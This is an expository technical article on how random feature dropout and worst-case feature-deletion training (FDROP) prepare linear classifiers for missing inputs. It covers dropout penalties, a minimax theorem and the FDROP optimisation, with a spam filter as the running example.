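# Random feature dropout and worst-case feature deletion: what each kind of training protects against

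## What deleting an input means and who chooses what is deleted

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to something based on a list of numbers describing it. A spam filter, for example, may take in how often each of a few dozen words occurs in an email and return either "spam" or "legitimate". Each number is a *feature*, or input to the classifier. In other applications, a feature is a pixel, a sensor reading, a blood test result or an exam score. Developers fit the classifier to training examples with known labels and can often make sure those examples are complete, but some features go missing once the classifier is in use.

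The damage from deleting features depends on how much weight the classifier puts on them. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, give the example of a word such as "hurricane", which may identify spam very well in the training data but not appear in later spam. A filter that relies almost entirely on that word then fails, even if the rest of the email contains plenty of evidence. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, took artificial data with 20 ordinary features, flipped each label with probability 0.2, and then added two features that were exact copies of the label. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard kind of linear classifier, made no test errors when one copy was missing. When both were missing, its error rate was 47.7%, close to chance. A classifier trained to handle missing features had an error rate of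 22% on the same data, so the ordinary features contained useful information that the SVM had not used.

Developers commonly prepare models for missing features in one of two ways. *Random feature dropout* deletes each input feature of each training example independently with a fixed probability, whatever the feature's value or importance. *Worst-case training* fits the model against the deletions that would raise its error most. Random deletion will sometimes remove "hurricane" too, which may discourage a filter from depending on that word, but might not discourage it enough to prepare the filter for worst-case deletions. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2014) shows that the penalty dropout in effect puts on a linear model's weights can allow a very large weight on a single feature.

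### Deletions, masks and budgets

*Deleting* a feature means replacing its value with an uninformative one. Globerson and Roweis use zero. This suits word counts, because an email filter receives the same zero whether a word was deleted or never appeared in the email. For an exam score, zero would mean a terrible grade, so an explicit "missing" marker works better. *SHIFT* (2026), a system that predicts patients' survival from genomic data, uses such markers. A marker also lets the model learn from the absence of a value, which can itself be informative. Another option is to substitute the same feature's value from a different example, which looks normal but gives no information about the current case.

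A *mask* lists which features are missing from one example. For an example $x$ with $d$ features, the mask is $m = (m_1, \dots, m_d)$, where $m_j = 1$ if feature $j$ is missing and $m_j = 0$ otherwise. If deleting a feature means setting it to zero, the model receives $x \circ (1-m)$, where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry.

An adversary who could delete every feature would defeat any classifier, so worst-case analysis needs a limit. The *deletion budget* $K$ is the largest number of features that may be missing from one example. Counting features treats them all alike, which is unrealistic for images, where a corner pixel matters much less than a central one. Dekel and colleagues therefore assign each feature a value and cap the total value the adversary may remove. When they gave every pixel of a handwritten digit the same value, an adversary with even a small budget could severely degrade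 every classifier they tried.

### Scores, margins and losses

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$, the bias:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{j} w_j x_j$$

The sign of this score gives the predicted label. The true label $y$ is, for example, $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. The *margin* $y\,s(x)$ is positive when the classifier is correct, and it is larger when a correct prediction is more confident. A feature's *contribution*, $y\,w_j x_j$, is the amount it adds to the margin, so setting the feature to zero lowers the margin by that amount.

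Training can use the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,s(x))$, to measure how bad a margin is. The loss is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. Developers usually add *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights such as half the sum of their squares, to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data (overfitting).

In an invented example, a spam email contains five suspicious words once each, and two filters score it with $b = -2.5$. A lopsided filter gives "hurricane" a weight of 3 and the other four words 0.5 each. An even filter gives all five words a weight of 1. Both score the complete email at 2.5, with no hinge loss. Deleting "hurricane" lowers the lopsided filter's score to −0.5, so the email gets through and the loss rises to 1.5. Deleting any one word lowers the even filter's score to 1.5, and its loss stays at zero.

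### The two training objectives

Random feature dropout minimises the average loss over random masks. Worst-case training minimises the loss under the most harmful mask within the budget. For $n$ training examples and a loss $\ell$, leaving out the regularisation term:

$$\text{random:}\quad \min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[\ell(x_i \circ (1-m),\, y_i)\big], \qquad m_j = 1 \text{ with probability } q$$

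$$\text{worst-case:}\quad \min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{m:\ \sum_j m_j \le K} \ell(x_i \circ (1-m),\, y_i)$$

A program can approximate the average by drawing masks and training on the damaged copies. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014) shows how to compute it exactly for some losses, as if the training set held infinitely many damaged copies. For a linear classifier, the maximum can be found without trying every possible mask, even though the number of masks grows rapidly with $K$, because the worst mask removes the $K$ largest positive contributions. FDROP, the training algorithm of Globerson and Roweis, uses this fact.

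With $q = 0.1$, the lopsided filter has an average hinge loss of about 0.17 on the invented email and the even filter about 0.05. With $K = 1$, the worst-case losses are 1.5 and 0. The even filter has the lower loss under both objectives, but the gap is much larger in the worst case. Random deletion makes the lopsided filter miss the email one time in ten, whereas a spammer who knows which word to drop gets through every time. If lopsided weights worked better on other emails, minimising the average loss could easily still produce them, despite the 0.17 on this one.

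A value of $q$ also can't be converted into an equivalent value of $K$, or the reverse. Random dropout doesn't limit how many features it deletes. At $q = 0.5$, it deletes an average of 392 pixels from a 784-pixel image, far more than a budget of, say, $K = 50$ allows. But it almost never deletes all of the 50 most damaging pixels at once.

### Where the methods came from

Training on deliberately damaged examples is older than the name "dropout". Wolf and Martin (2004), in *Regularization Through Feature Knock Out*, copied a training example, picked one feature at random and replaced its value with the one from another random example. They wanted to prevent overfitting on small datasets by encouraging redundancy, so that the remaining features would carry the information lost from the replaced one. They also made a version for boosting, which builds a classifier by adding simple rules one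 at a time. *Robust Boosting for Learning from Few Examples* describes this version, in which the algorithm knocks out the feature that the newest rule has just used. The choice therefore depends on the classifier, but the algorithm doesn't search for the worst deletion. Globerson and Roweis published the full worst-case version in 2006, and their phrase "nightmare at test time" became the usual name for the problem.

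Dropout dates from *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which describes neural networks trained with half of their feature detectors left out at random on each training example. Those detectors are hidden units, values that a network computes between its input and its output. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) often found it best to drop about 20% of the inputs and 50% of the hidden units. They used dropout to reduce overfitting, and at test time they kept every unit and scaled the weights down to compensate.

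Random feature dropout drops only inputs, not hidden units. Training determines what hidden units compute, so it can make some units compensate for the loss of others, but it cannot create redundancy among inputs if the data lack it. Results about dropping hidden units are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a sensor fails.

### Who chooses the mask

Statisticians classify missing data by what the mask depends on. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) defines data as missing completely at random if the mask is independent of the example, missing at random if it depends only on the features that remain available, and missing not at random if it may depend on the missing values themselves. None of these definitions involves the model, so when choosing between random and worst-case training, it is more useful to ask who or what picks the mask and whether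 the choice responds to the classifier.

In the mildest case, each feature is deleted independently at random, as when pixels in a camera fail one by one. Random feature dropout simulates this case. Current practice often differs slightly. During training, *SHIFT* first draws the number of features to hide from a patient's record, from none to half of them by default, and then picks that many at random. The model therefore trains on both nearly complete records and records missing many features, but a feature's importance does not affect its chance of being hidden.

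Related features can also go missing together by chance. Dekel and colleagues point out that in medical diagnosis, different insurance policies cover different sets of tests, and a contaminated blood sample spoils every measurement taken from it. They describe such losses as neither adversarial nor purely random. Losing features as a group matters because features in the same group are often redundant. If two tests on the same sample measure nearly the same thing, independent deletion usually leaves at least one of them, but contamination spoils both.

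People with an interest in the outcome may also choose what is deleted. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) study applicants to American colleges who take both the SAT and the ACT, the two main admission tests, and report only the score that helps them. What is missing therefore depends on the classifier. This *strategic withholding* differs from worst-case deletion because applicants want to be accepted, not to cause errors. A worst-case adversary would hide a strong candidate's good score, which the candidate has no reason to do.

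The harshest chooser is an adversary who knows the model's inner workings and picks the most damaging mask for each example. A spammer who can probe a filter comes close, but only for spam, since nobody deletes words from legitimate mail to get it blocked. This adversary is mostly a hypothetical used for planning, and researchers disagree about how useful it is. Globerson and Roweis adopt it because nobody can say in advance how features will disappear, and a worst-case analysis doesn't require a model of how they do. Dekel and colleagues add that a classifier trained to tolerate adversarial noise will certainly tolerate less deliberate kinds. Van der Maaten and colleagues argue, in effect, that the worst case is much rarer in practice than random loss and that training for it takes a lot of computation.

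The argument from Dekel and colleagues holds when at most $K$ features are deleted, since no such deletion can do more harm than the worst one. But worst-case training does not necessarily give the *lowest* error under random deletion, and it guarantees nothing when more than $K$ features are deleted by chance. The worst case also depends on what the adversary can do. *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) proves that dropout is the best response to an adversary who can only choose a probability distribution for noise that multiplies the inputs. This adversary is much weaker than one who chooses which features to delete after seeing the email.

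### One mask for each example or one for all

Deletions can vary between examples, as when a spammer drops different words from different messages, or be the same for all of them, as when a dead pixel is missing from every picture a camera takes. Under random deletion, this difference does not affect the average loss, because we can average over masks and examples in either order. It affects only the spread of outcomes, because with a shared mask one unlucky failure harms every prediction at once.

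For worst-case deletion, using the same mask for every example changes the objective. Suppose a filter can recognize one spam email only by the word "hurricane" and another only by "refund", and $K = 1$. An adversary who picks a mask for each email can defeat the filter on both, while one who must use a single mask can defeat it on only one. The shared-mask version is therefore less pessimistic, but it is also harder to compute. Globerson and Roweis found no efficient way to identify the worst shared mask without trying them all, and in many of their problems $K$ had to be around 10. With the 57 words of their public spam dataset, that would mean trying about 43 billion masks.

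### Training and testing as separate choices

The deletions a developer uses in training can differ from those that occur afterwards. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026), a study of methods for filling in missing values, trains with 10% or 30% of values missing and tests with 10% to 70% missing. It separately changes the mechanism that determines which values are missing while holding the rate fixed. The amount deleted can reduce performance by itself. In *MIRRAMS* (2025), which trains models for tabular data with extra random masking, performance improves as the masking rate rises and then deteriorates. The paper attributes this effect to a mismatch between simulated and real missingness.

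For random and worst-case deletion, the separation gives four combinations.

| | Tested under random deletion | Tested under worst-case deletion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with random deletion** | van der Maaten and colleagues: digits with randomly blanked pixels | The opening question |
| **Trained with worst-case deletion** | Globerson and Roweis: digits with randomly deleted pixels | Dekel and colleagues: a simulated adversary attacks each classifier |

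The top right cell covers models that are trained with random deletions and then face deliberately chosen ones. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) is a related example. It trains a classifier on signs partly covered by randomly drawn pairs of masks, and the classifier then has to withstand an attacker who places a misleading patch. The example fits only loosely, because the attacker alters pixels and the defence covers them up.

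Comparisons between the two kinds of training often test only random deletion, whatever their headings suggest, so a method can do best in them and still fail when an adversary chooses what to delete. Globerson and Roweis trained against the worst case but deleted the digits' pixels at random in the test. van der Maaten and colleagues used the same design to compare their method with FDROP, as did *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015). Both present the test as the "nightmare" scenario.

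In these digit experiments, the test conditions also influence training. Globerson and Roweis set $K$, and van der Maaten and colleagues set $q$, by measuring performance on held-out images with the same level of random deletion as the test images. $K$ is therefore tuned to random deletion rather than chosen to predict what an adversary can do, and both methods benefit from the developer knowing in advance how many pixels will be deleted.

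## What random dropout guards against in theory

For a linear model with squared loss, the average loss under random feature dropout is exactly the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the weights. The penalty shows which kinds of reliance on a feature increase the average loss when features are randomly deleted. A separate theorem describes the disturbances for which dropout is the best possible preparation.

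Most papers on this theory write $\delta$ instead of $q$ for the deletion probability and multiply every surviving feature by $1/(1-\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.2$, a surviving value of 4 becomes 5. The feature survives four times in five, so its average is still 4.

### The penalty for squared loss

Dropout with rescaling multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a random number:

$$\xi_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } \delta \\ 1/(1-\delta) & \text{with probability } 1-\delta \end{cases}$$

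This multiplier has mean 1 and variance $\delta/(1-\delta)$. Suppose the model predicts a number $y$ with the score $\sum_j w_j x_j$. (Dropout never deletes the bias, so the algebra can ignore it.) The expected squared error of any random prediction equals the squared error of its average plus its variance. Here the average prediction is the ordinary score, because the multipliers have mean 1. The variances of the separate terms add up, because the multipliers are independent:

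$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\big(y - \textstyle\sum_j w_j \xi_j x_j\big)^2\Big] = \big(y - \textstyle\sum_j w_j x_j\big)^2 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

Averaging over $n$ training examples gives the whole objective:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(y_i - \textstyle\sum_j w_j x_{ij}\big)^2 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j w_j^2 \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_{ij}^2\Big)$$

The penalty on each feature is its weight squared times the feature's mean squared value, multiplied by a factor that is 0.11 at $\delta = 0.1$, 1 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 9 at $\delta = 0.9$.

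Because the penalty squares each weight, it is larger when the weight is concentrated on fewer features. The word weights in the invented example add up to 5 for both the lopsided and the even spam filter, but their squares add up to 10 for the lopsided filter and 5 for the even one, so the lopsided filter's penalty on that email is twice as large. If $k$ identical features share a total weight $W$ equally, the penalty is proportional to $W^2/k$. Dropout therefore spreads weight over redundant features when the data contain them. When no other feature carries the same information, training can only shrink the weight, which reduces the variance but leaves the model just as dependent on that feature.

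Squaring also removes the sign of a contribution, so dropout penalises a feature that pulls the score towards the wrong answer as much as one that pulls equally hard towards the right answer. An adversary would delete only the helpful feature.

### Ridge regression and dropout

Ridge regression is linear regression with squared-weight regularisation, $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$. If all features have the same mean square, dropout on a linear model is ridge regression with a particular $\lambda$. If they don't, the two methods differ in how they respond to units of measurement. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, give the dropout solution as

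$$w = \Big(X^\top X + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\Lambda\Big)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $X$ holds one training example per row and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal part of $X^\top X$. Ridge regression has a multiple of the identity matrix in place of the $\Lambda$ term. If a developer switches a length from metres to centimetres, the dropout solution divides its weight by 100 and makes the same predictions as before. The ridge solution changes its predictions.

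The difference comes from the noise that each penalty represents. Van der Maaten and colleagues show that adding noise with mean zero and fixed variance to every feature gives exactly ridge regression. Dropout noise grows with the feature's value, because deleting a large value changes the score more than deleting a small one. (One formula in their 2014 paper gives the dropout factor as $q(1-q)$, but their table of variances implies $q/(1-q)$. At a deletion rate of $q = 0.9$, these are 0.09 and 9.) In practice, dropout often differs little from ridge regression, since statisticians usually put features on a common scale before fitting a ridge model.

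More data does not remove the effect of the dropout penalty. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, at a fixed $\delta$, the weights generally converge to values different from the best ones for complete data. In linear regression, they converge to the best linear predictor for data that still have dropout noise at rate $\delta$. This is the right target if features will go missing at that rate, with the surviving features rescaled. Otherwise, it leads to lasting prediction error.

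### Averaging over all masks at once

An example with $d$ features has $2^d$ possible masks, over a million for 20 features, so developers usually sample them. Training on $M$ damaged copies of each example takes more computation as $M$ grows. In *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2013) avoid the copies by training on a formula for the average loss. They call the method marginalised corrupted features (MCF), because "marginalising" is the statistical term for averaging out a random quantity.

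For squared loss, MCF needs only the mean and variance of each damaged feature, as in the derivation above. The exponential loss, $\exp(-y\,s(x))$, which some boosting algorithms use, also has an exact average. The exponential turns a sum over features into a product, and because the deletions are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[e^{-y\sum_j w_j \xi_j x_j}\Big] = \prod_{j=1}^{d}\Big[\delta + (1-\delta)\,e^{-y w_j x_j/(1-\delta)}\Big]$$

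So $d$ factors replace $2^d$ masks.

The logarithm in the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-y\,s(x)})$, rules out such a formula, so MCF minimises an upper bound instead. The average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so the expected logistic loss is at most $\ln(1+P)$, where $P$ is the product above. This bound can be loose. For a single feature with a contribution of −5 and $\delta = 0.5$, the margin is either 0 or −10, the true average loss is about 5.3, and the bound is about 9.3. With a contribution of +5, the average loss is about 0.35 and the bound is about 0.41. The bound therefore overstates the loss on examples that the classifier gets badly wrong. The 2014 paper adds a family of bounds that includes this one, and training can pick the tightest.

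The computation stays manageable because training time still grows in proportion to the number of examples. The 2013 paper reports that computing each gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, takes about twice as long for exponential loss and ten times as long for logistic loss. In a test on book reviews, the error fell as $M$ rose and was lowest for the exact average.

Most dropout training still draws fresh masks at each step. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that little theory covers training with sampled masks. The formulas describe the objective that sampling approximates, but a particular training run may end somewhat away from that objective's minimum.

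### A penalty that adapts to the data

Logistic regression converts a score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$, that the label is positive. It belongs to a family called *generalised linear models*, which also includes linear regression and Poisson regression for counts. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that dropout amounts to a penalty throughout this family. Apart from terms that don't involve the weights, the loss on one example has the form $A(s) - y\,s$, where $A$ is a convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards or is straight. Rescaling keeps the average score unchanged, so dropout has no effect on the average of $y\,s$. It adds only

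$$R(w) = \sum_i \Big(\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[A(s(x_i \circ \xi))\big] - A(s(x_i))\Big)$$

which is never negative, because $A$ is convex.

Labels do not appear in the penalty $R$, so it is the same whether the classifier gets an example right or wrong, and unlabelled examples can help to estimate it. Wager and colleagues used 50,000 unlabelled film reviews in this way, which raised the accuracy of a classifier based on single words from 87.78% to 89.52%.

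For logistic regression, they approximate the penalty by

$$R(w) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2 w_j^2$$

Unlike the squared-loss penalty, the approximate penalty includes the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$. This factor is 0.25 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, so the penalty is small where the classifier is confident. Examples in which a feature is zero add nothing to the penalty on its weight. A large weight therefore adds little to the penalty if the feature is usually absent and the classifier is confident whenever it is present. The sum of $p_i(1-p_i)x_{ij}^2$ over the examples also measures how sharply the training loss curves as $w_j$ changes. Statisticians use this curvature to estimate the Fisher information, which is the amount of information the data provide about a weight. Dropout thus acts roughly like ridge regression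 after each feature has been rescaled according to its information.

Wager and colleagues tested this reasoning on simulated data with 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They trained on 75 examples and averaged over 100 runs. On test examples with active useful features, dropout was right 73% of the time and an ordinary squared-weight penalty was right 66% of the time. Over all test examples, most of which contained no signal, the figures were 55% and 53%. The useful features came in groups of ten that were active together. This matters because, as they note, dropout favours only those rare, informative features that combine with others to produce confident predictions.

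This preference has a drawback when features go missing, because a word like "hurricane", which spammers may drop, can get a large weight with little penalty.

### How large a single weight can grow

The approximation above is least accurate for very confident predictions, which large weights produce. Helmbold and Long therefore analysed the exact penalty for logistic regression. They prove that if only one weight is non-zero, the average penalty per example is at most $\delta \ln 2$ times the share of examples in which that feature is non-zero, however large the weight becomes. Deleting the only feature in use leaves a score of zero, so the classifier gives each class a probability of 1/2 and the logistic loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For a word that occurs in 10% of emails and $\delta = 0.5$, the penalty stays below 0.035, whereas a ridge penalty on the same weight grows without limit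 as the weight increases.

With several features, the exact penalty depends on whether they push the score in the same direction. If two features do, raising the smaller weight from zero can lower the penalty, so dropout favors using both. If they push in opposite directions on some example, scaling up both weights makes the penalty grow without bound.

Helmbold and Long construct a case in which dropout leads to errors. Every example has a positive label, and the first feature points the right way 90% of the time. On each example, the other features that point the right way are chosen at random and outnumber the rest by one, so a majority vote of these other features is always correct. With more than 125 features and $\delta = 0.5$, dropout nevertheless produces a classifier that errs at least 10% of the time on complete data, while a weak squared-weight penalty produces a perfect one. Relying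 on the first feature makes sense as preparation for random deletion, because a majority of one rarely remains intact when half the features are randomly deleted, but an adversary could exploit that reliance. Helmbold and Long also give an opposite case with two features, one of which is nearly perfect but needs a large weight. There, the classifier trained with dropout makes no errors, while one trained with a squared-weight penalty of moderate strength misclassifies at least a seventh of the data.

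Dropout resembles ridge regression even less in neural networks. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) tried to replace dropout with a fitted ridge penalty in ten networks that classify handwritten digits, retraining each network from the same starting weights. Median accuracy was 98.345% with dropout, 97.85% with the ridge penalty and 97.86% with neither, so the ridge penalty recovered none of dropout's benefit. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) finds that in very wide networks the dropout penalty persists only under some settings of the learning rate and dropout rate. In the main case it analyses, adding the penalty directly has the same effect as dropout.

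### Dropout as the answer to an adversary

The penalty describes what dropout does to the weights. In the published version of their paper, Blanchet and colleagues (2023) ask which disturbances of the inputs dropout best prepares a model for. They set up a game between a statistician, who chooses the weights to make the expected loss small, and an opponent, conventionally called nature, who chooses noise to make it large. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of a generalised linear model, which is the squared loss (up to constants) for linear regression and the logistic loss for logistic regression.

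Nature multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a random number $\xi_j$ and may choose any distribution for it that meets these conditions:

- $\xi_j$ always lies between 0 and $1/(1-\delta)$.
- Its mean is 1.
- It is independent of the multipliers for the other features.
- It is independent of the example and its label.

Let $\mathcal{U}_\delta$ be the set of all noise distributions that qualify. The theorem requires only that the expected loss be finite for all of them. Then, for *every* choice of weights $w$,

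$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}_\delta} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(x \circ \xi, y; w)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{dropout}}\big[\ell(x \circ \xi, y; w)\big]$$

where $\ell(\cdot\,; w)$ is the loss with weights $w$ and the expectations also average over the training data. No permitted noise does more damage than dropout noise, so the weights that minimise the dropout loss also minimise the worst loss nature can cause. This is what it means for dropout to be the *minimax* solution. If such weights exist, they form a Nash equilibrium with dropout noise: neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The result also holds if each feature has its own $\delta_j$.

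The proof relies on convexity. With the example, the weights and all other multipliers fixed, the score is a straight-line function of the multiplier $\xi_j$. The loss is convex in the score, so it is also convex in $\xi_j$. A convex curve never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, so replacing any value inside the permitted interval with a random choice between the two endpoints that has the same mean never lowers the expected loss. The only distribution on the endpoints 0 and $1/(1-\delta)$ with mean 1 is dropout noise, which gives 0 with probability $\delta$ and $1/(1-\delta)$ otherwise. Because the multipliers are independent, the same argument applies to each feature in turn.

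With squared loss, for example, the damage depends only on the variance of the multipliers. When $\delta = 0.5$, a multiplier that is always 1 has variance 0, one spread evenly between 0 and 2 has variance 1/3, and dropout noise, which is either 0 or 2, has variance 1.

Therefore, if any noise in the set disturbs the training data, the trained model's expected loss is at most its exact dropout loss on the original training data.

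### What the theorem covers

The theory covers complete data, because a multiplier that always equals 1 meets every condition. It also covers random deletion at any rate below $\delta$, if the remaining features are rescaled to match the actual rate. It covers a poorly calibrated sensor if the sensor's random error factor averages 1 and never exceeds $1/(1-\delta)$. When $\delta = 0.2$, this allows readings up to 25% too high.

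Random dropout also guards against an opponent who knows the weights, as long as the noise still meets the conditions. The equation holds for every set of weights, so the opponent may choose the noise after training. But the conditions limit how useful this knowledge is. For example, they forbid always deleting the feature with the largest weight, because its multiplier would then have mean 0.

The theorem does not apply to an opponent who looks at the example before choosing the noise. Suppose "hurricane" appears in 10% of emails and $\delta = 0.1$. Dropout noise removes the word from a tenth of the emails that contain it. A spammer who reads each email first can set the multiplier to 0 whenever the word is present and to $1/0.9$ whenever it is absent. Over all emails, this multiplier has exactly the distribution of dropout noise, with a value of 0 a tenth of the time and a mean of 1. But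 it deletes the word from every email that contains it, because multiplying an absent word by $1/0.9$ changes nothing. The spammer has broken only the rule that the noise must be independent of the example. An opponent who consults the label, or who combines the weights with the example to find the largest contributions, breaks the same rule. Worst-case deletion works this way, so the theorem gives no protection against it.

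The requirement that the mean be 1 excludes the more ordinary case of sensor failure, in which the remaining sensors do not increase their readings to compensate. Suppose a linear model correctly predicts the value 1 by adding 100 contributions of 0.01, and the dropout rate is $\delta = 0.1$. With rescaling, the expected squared error under dropout is about 0.0011. If sensors fail at the same rate without rescaling, the average prediction drops to 0.9 and the expected squared error is about 0.0109, roughly ten times the limit that holds when the mean is 1.

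A developer who knows the failure rate can correct for this. Helmbold and Long show that the weights learned without rescaling are $1/(1-\delta)$ times the weights learned with it. The larger weights suit inputs whose features go missing at rate $\delta$, and the smaller ones suit inputs with no missing features. If the rate is unknown or changes, neither set of weights will be right all the time.

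Features that disappear together, such as blood tests from one contaminated sample, violate the requirement that the multipliers be independent. For such correlated noise, Blanchet and colleagues derive "block dropout", which deletes whole groups of features at once. To use it, the developer has to know which features belong together.

The theorem also requires the loss to be convex in the score, and it does not extend easily to neural networks. The 2020 version of the paper shows that it applies to the hidden units that feed a network's output layer. For the network's inputs, the paper gives only a rough argument, which assumes very small noise and a linear regression as the output layer. The proof therefore does not cover a network whose input sensors may fail.

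Even when every condition holds, the guarantee applies to the expected loss over random draws of the noise. It does not usefully limit the damage from the most harmful mask, which may be so rare that it hardly affects the average.

### Choosing the deletion rate

Blanchet and colleagues also propose a rule for setting $\delta$, intended to make the dropout loss a cautious estimate of the model's loss on new data rather than to prepare the model for missing inputs. With ordinary fitting and a large sample, the training loss underestimates the loss on new data about half the time. The dropout loss is higher than the ordinary training loss, so with a suitable $\delta$ it can be an estimate that is rarely too low.

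Chance variation in the training loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the added penalty should shrink at the same pace. The rule is

$$\delta = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad c = \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma}{\mu}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance that the estimate is too low, and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the standard normal distribution, about 1.28 for $\alpha = 0.1$. The symbol $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss across examples, and $\mu$ is the rate at which the expected loss rises as $\delta$ increases from zero. As $n$ grows, the probability that the dropout loss on the training data is at least the model's expected loss on new data approaches $1-\alpha$.

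In one simulated regression with 100 features and 50 examples, $\sigma$ was about 0.71 and $\mu$ was 0.5, so the rule gave $\delta \approx 0.26$. In another, with 10 features, 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the dropout loss was at least as high as the true loss in 88% of runs, close to the intended 90%. The figure was 52% when the researchers chose $\delta$ by cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out parts of the training data, and 40% for ordinary least squares.

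These percentages are for new examples with every feature present. With 5,000 examples instead of 50, the rule would set $\delta$ in the first simulation to about 0.026, and with unlimited data it would set $\delta$ to zero. But a developer who expects a tenth of the sensors to fail needs a deletion rate near 0.1 regardless of how much training data there is.

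## What worst-case training guards against in theory

The dropout theorem does not cover an opponent who sees each example before choosing which features to delete. Worst-case training prepares a model for this opponent, assuming only a limit on how many features can be deleted. FDROP applies this training to linear classifiers, for which the most harmful deletion is easy to find.

### The most harmful deletion

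The worst mask for example $i$ removes the $K$ largest positive contributions $y_i w_j x_{ij}$. Let $S_i$ be their sum. The worst-case hinge loss is then

$$h_i = \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i\,s(x_i) + S_i\big)$$

An example therefore has zero loss only if its margin with every feature present is at least $1 + S_i$. Both invented spam filters have a margin of 2.5 on the complete email. With $K = 1$, the even filter needs a margin of 2, so its loss is zero. The lopsided filter needs a margin of 4 because "hurricane" alone contributes 3, so its loss is $4 - 2.5 = 1.5$.

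FDROP minimises $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i h_i$, where $C$ weights the training losses relative to the regularisation. With $K = 0$, this is an ordinary SVM.

### Turning the contest into one minimisation

Training minimises over the weights while the adversary maximises over the masks, and standard solvers cannot handle a problem that combines the two. Globerson and Roweis remove the maximisation in three steps.

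The first step is to write $S_i$ as its own optimisation problem. The adversary picks $m_{ij} \in \{0,1\}$ to maximise $\sum_j m_{ij}\,y_i w_j x_{ij}$, with at most $K$ of the $m_{ij}$ equal to 1.

The next step is to let $m_{ij}$ take any value between 0 and 1, as if the adversary could delete half a feature. This doesn't help the adversary, since spending the whole budget on the largest contributions is still optimal. But it makes the problem a *linear program*, which has a linear objective and linear constraints.

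Every linear program that maximises something has a *dual*, a companion program that minimises something else and, in cases like this one, reaches the same value. Here the dual is

$$S_i = \min_{z_i,\,v_{ij}}\ K z_i + \sum_j v_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i + v_{ij} \ge y_i w_j x_{ij},\quad v_{ij} \ge 0,\quad z_i \ge 0$$

The variable $z_i$ acts as a threshold that adds $K$ times its value to the total, and $v_{ij}$ is the amount by which a contribution exceeds it. For the lopsided filter with $K = 2$, the two largest contributions are 3 and 0.5, so $S_i$ should be 3.5. A threshold of 0.5 adds 1, and "hurricane" exceeds it by 2.5, so the total is 3.5. A threshold of 0 gives 5, and a threshold of 3 gives 6.

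Training and the dual are now both minimisations, so a solver can handle them together:

$$\min\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{aligned} &\xi_i \ge 1 - y_i\,s(x_i) + K z_i + \textstyle\sum_j v_{ij}, \quad \xi_i \ge 0\\ &z_i + v_{ij} \ge y_i w_j x_{ij}, \quad v_{ij} \ge 0, \quad z_i \ge 0 \end{aligned}$$

This is a convex quadratic program, so any minimum that a solver finds is the best one overall. (In the 2006 formulas the adversary must delete exactly $K$ features, and the condition $z_i \ge 0$ is absent. The two versions differ only on examples where fewer than $K$ features have contributions of zero or more.)

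### What FDROP costs to compute

Each example needs its own threshold and its own $v_{ij}$ for every feature, so the number of variables grows as $O(nd)$, for $n$ examples and $d$ features. With 1,000 of each, an SVM has about 2,000 variables and FDROP about a million, which Globerson and Roweis regard as roughly the largest feasible size. *Convex Learning with Invariances*, by Teo, Globerson and colleagues, puts the number for the full MNIST set of handwritten digits at around ten million and calls solving such a program impractical.

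Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis avoid the large program with a *bundle method* in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (2008), edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. In each round, the method sorts the contributions under the current weights, deletes the top $K$ from every example and computes how the loss on the resulting examples changes with the weights. This gives a linear lower bound on the loss. A small quadratic program then finds the best weights given all the bounds so far, and the method stops when the upper and lower bounds on the objective nearly meet. Time and memory per round grow linearly with $nd$, and a few hundred rounds were enough in practice.

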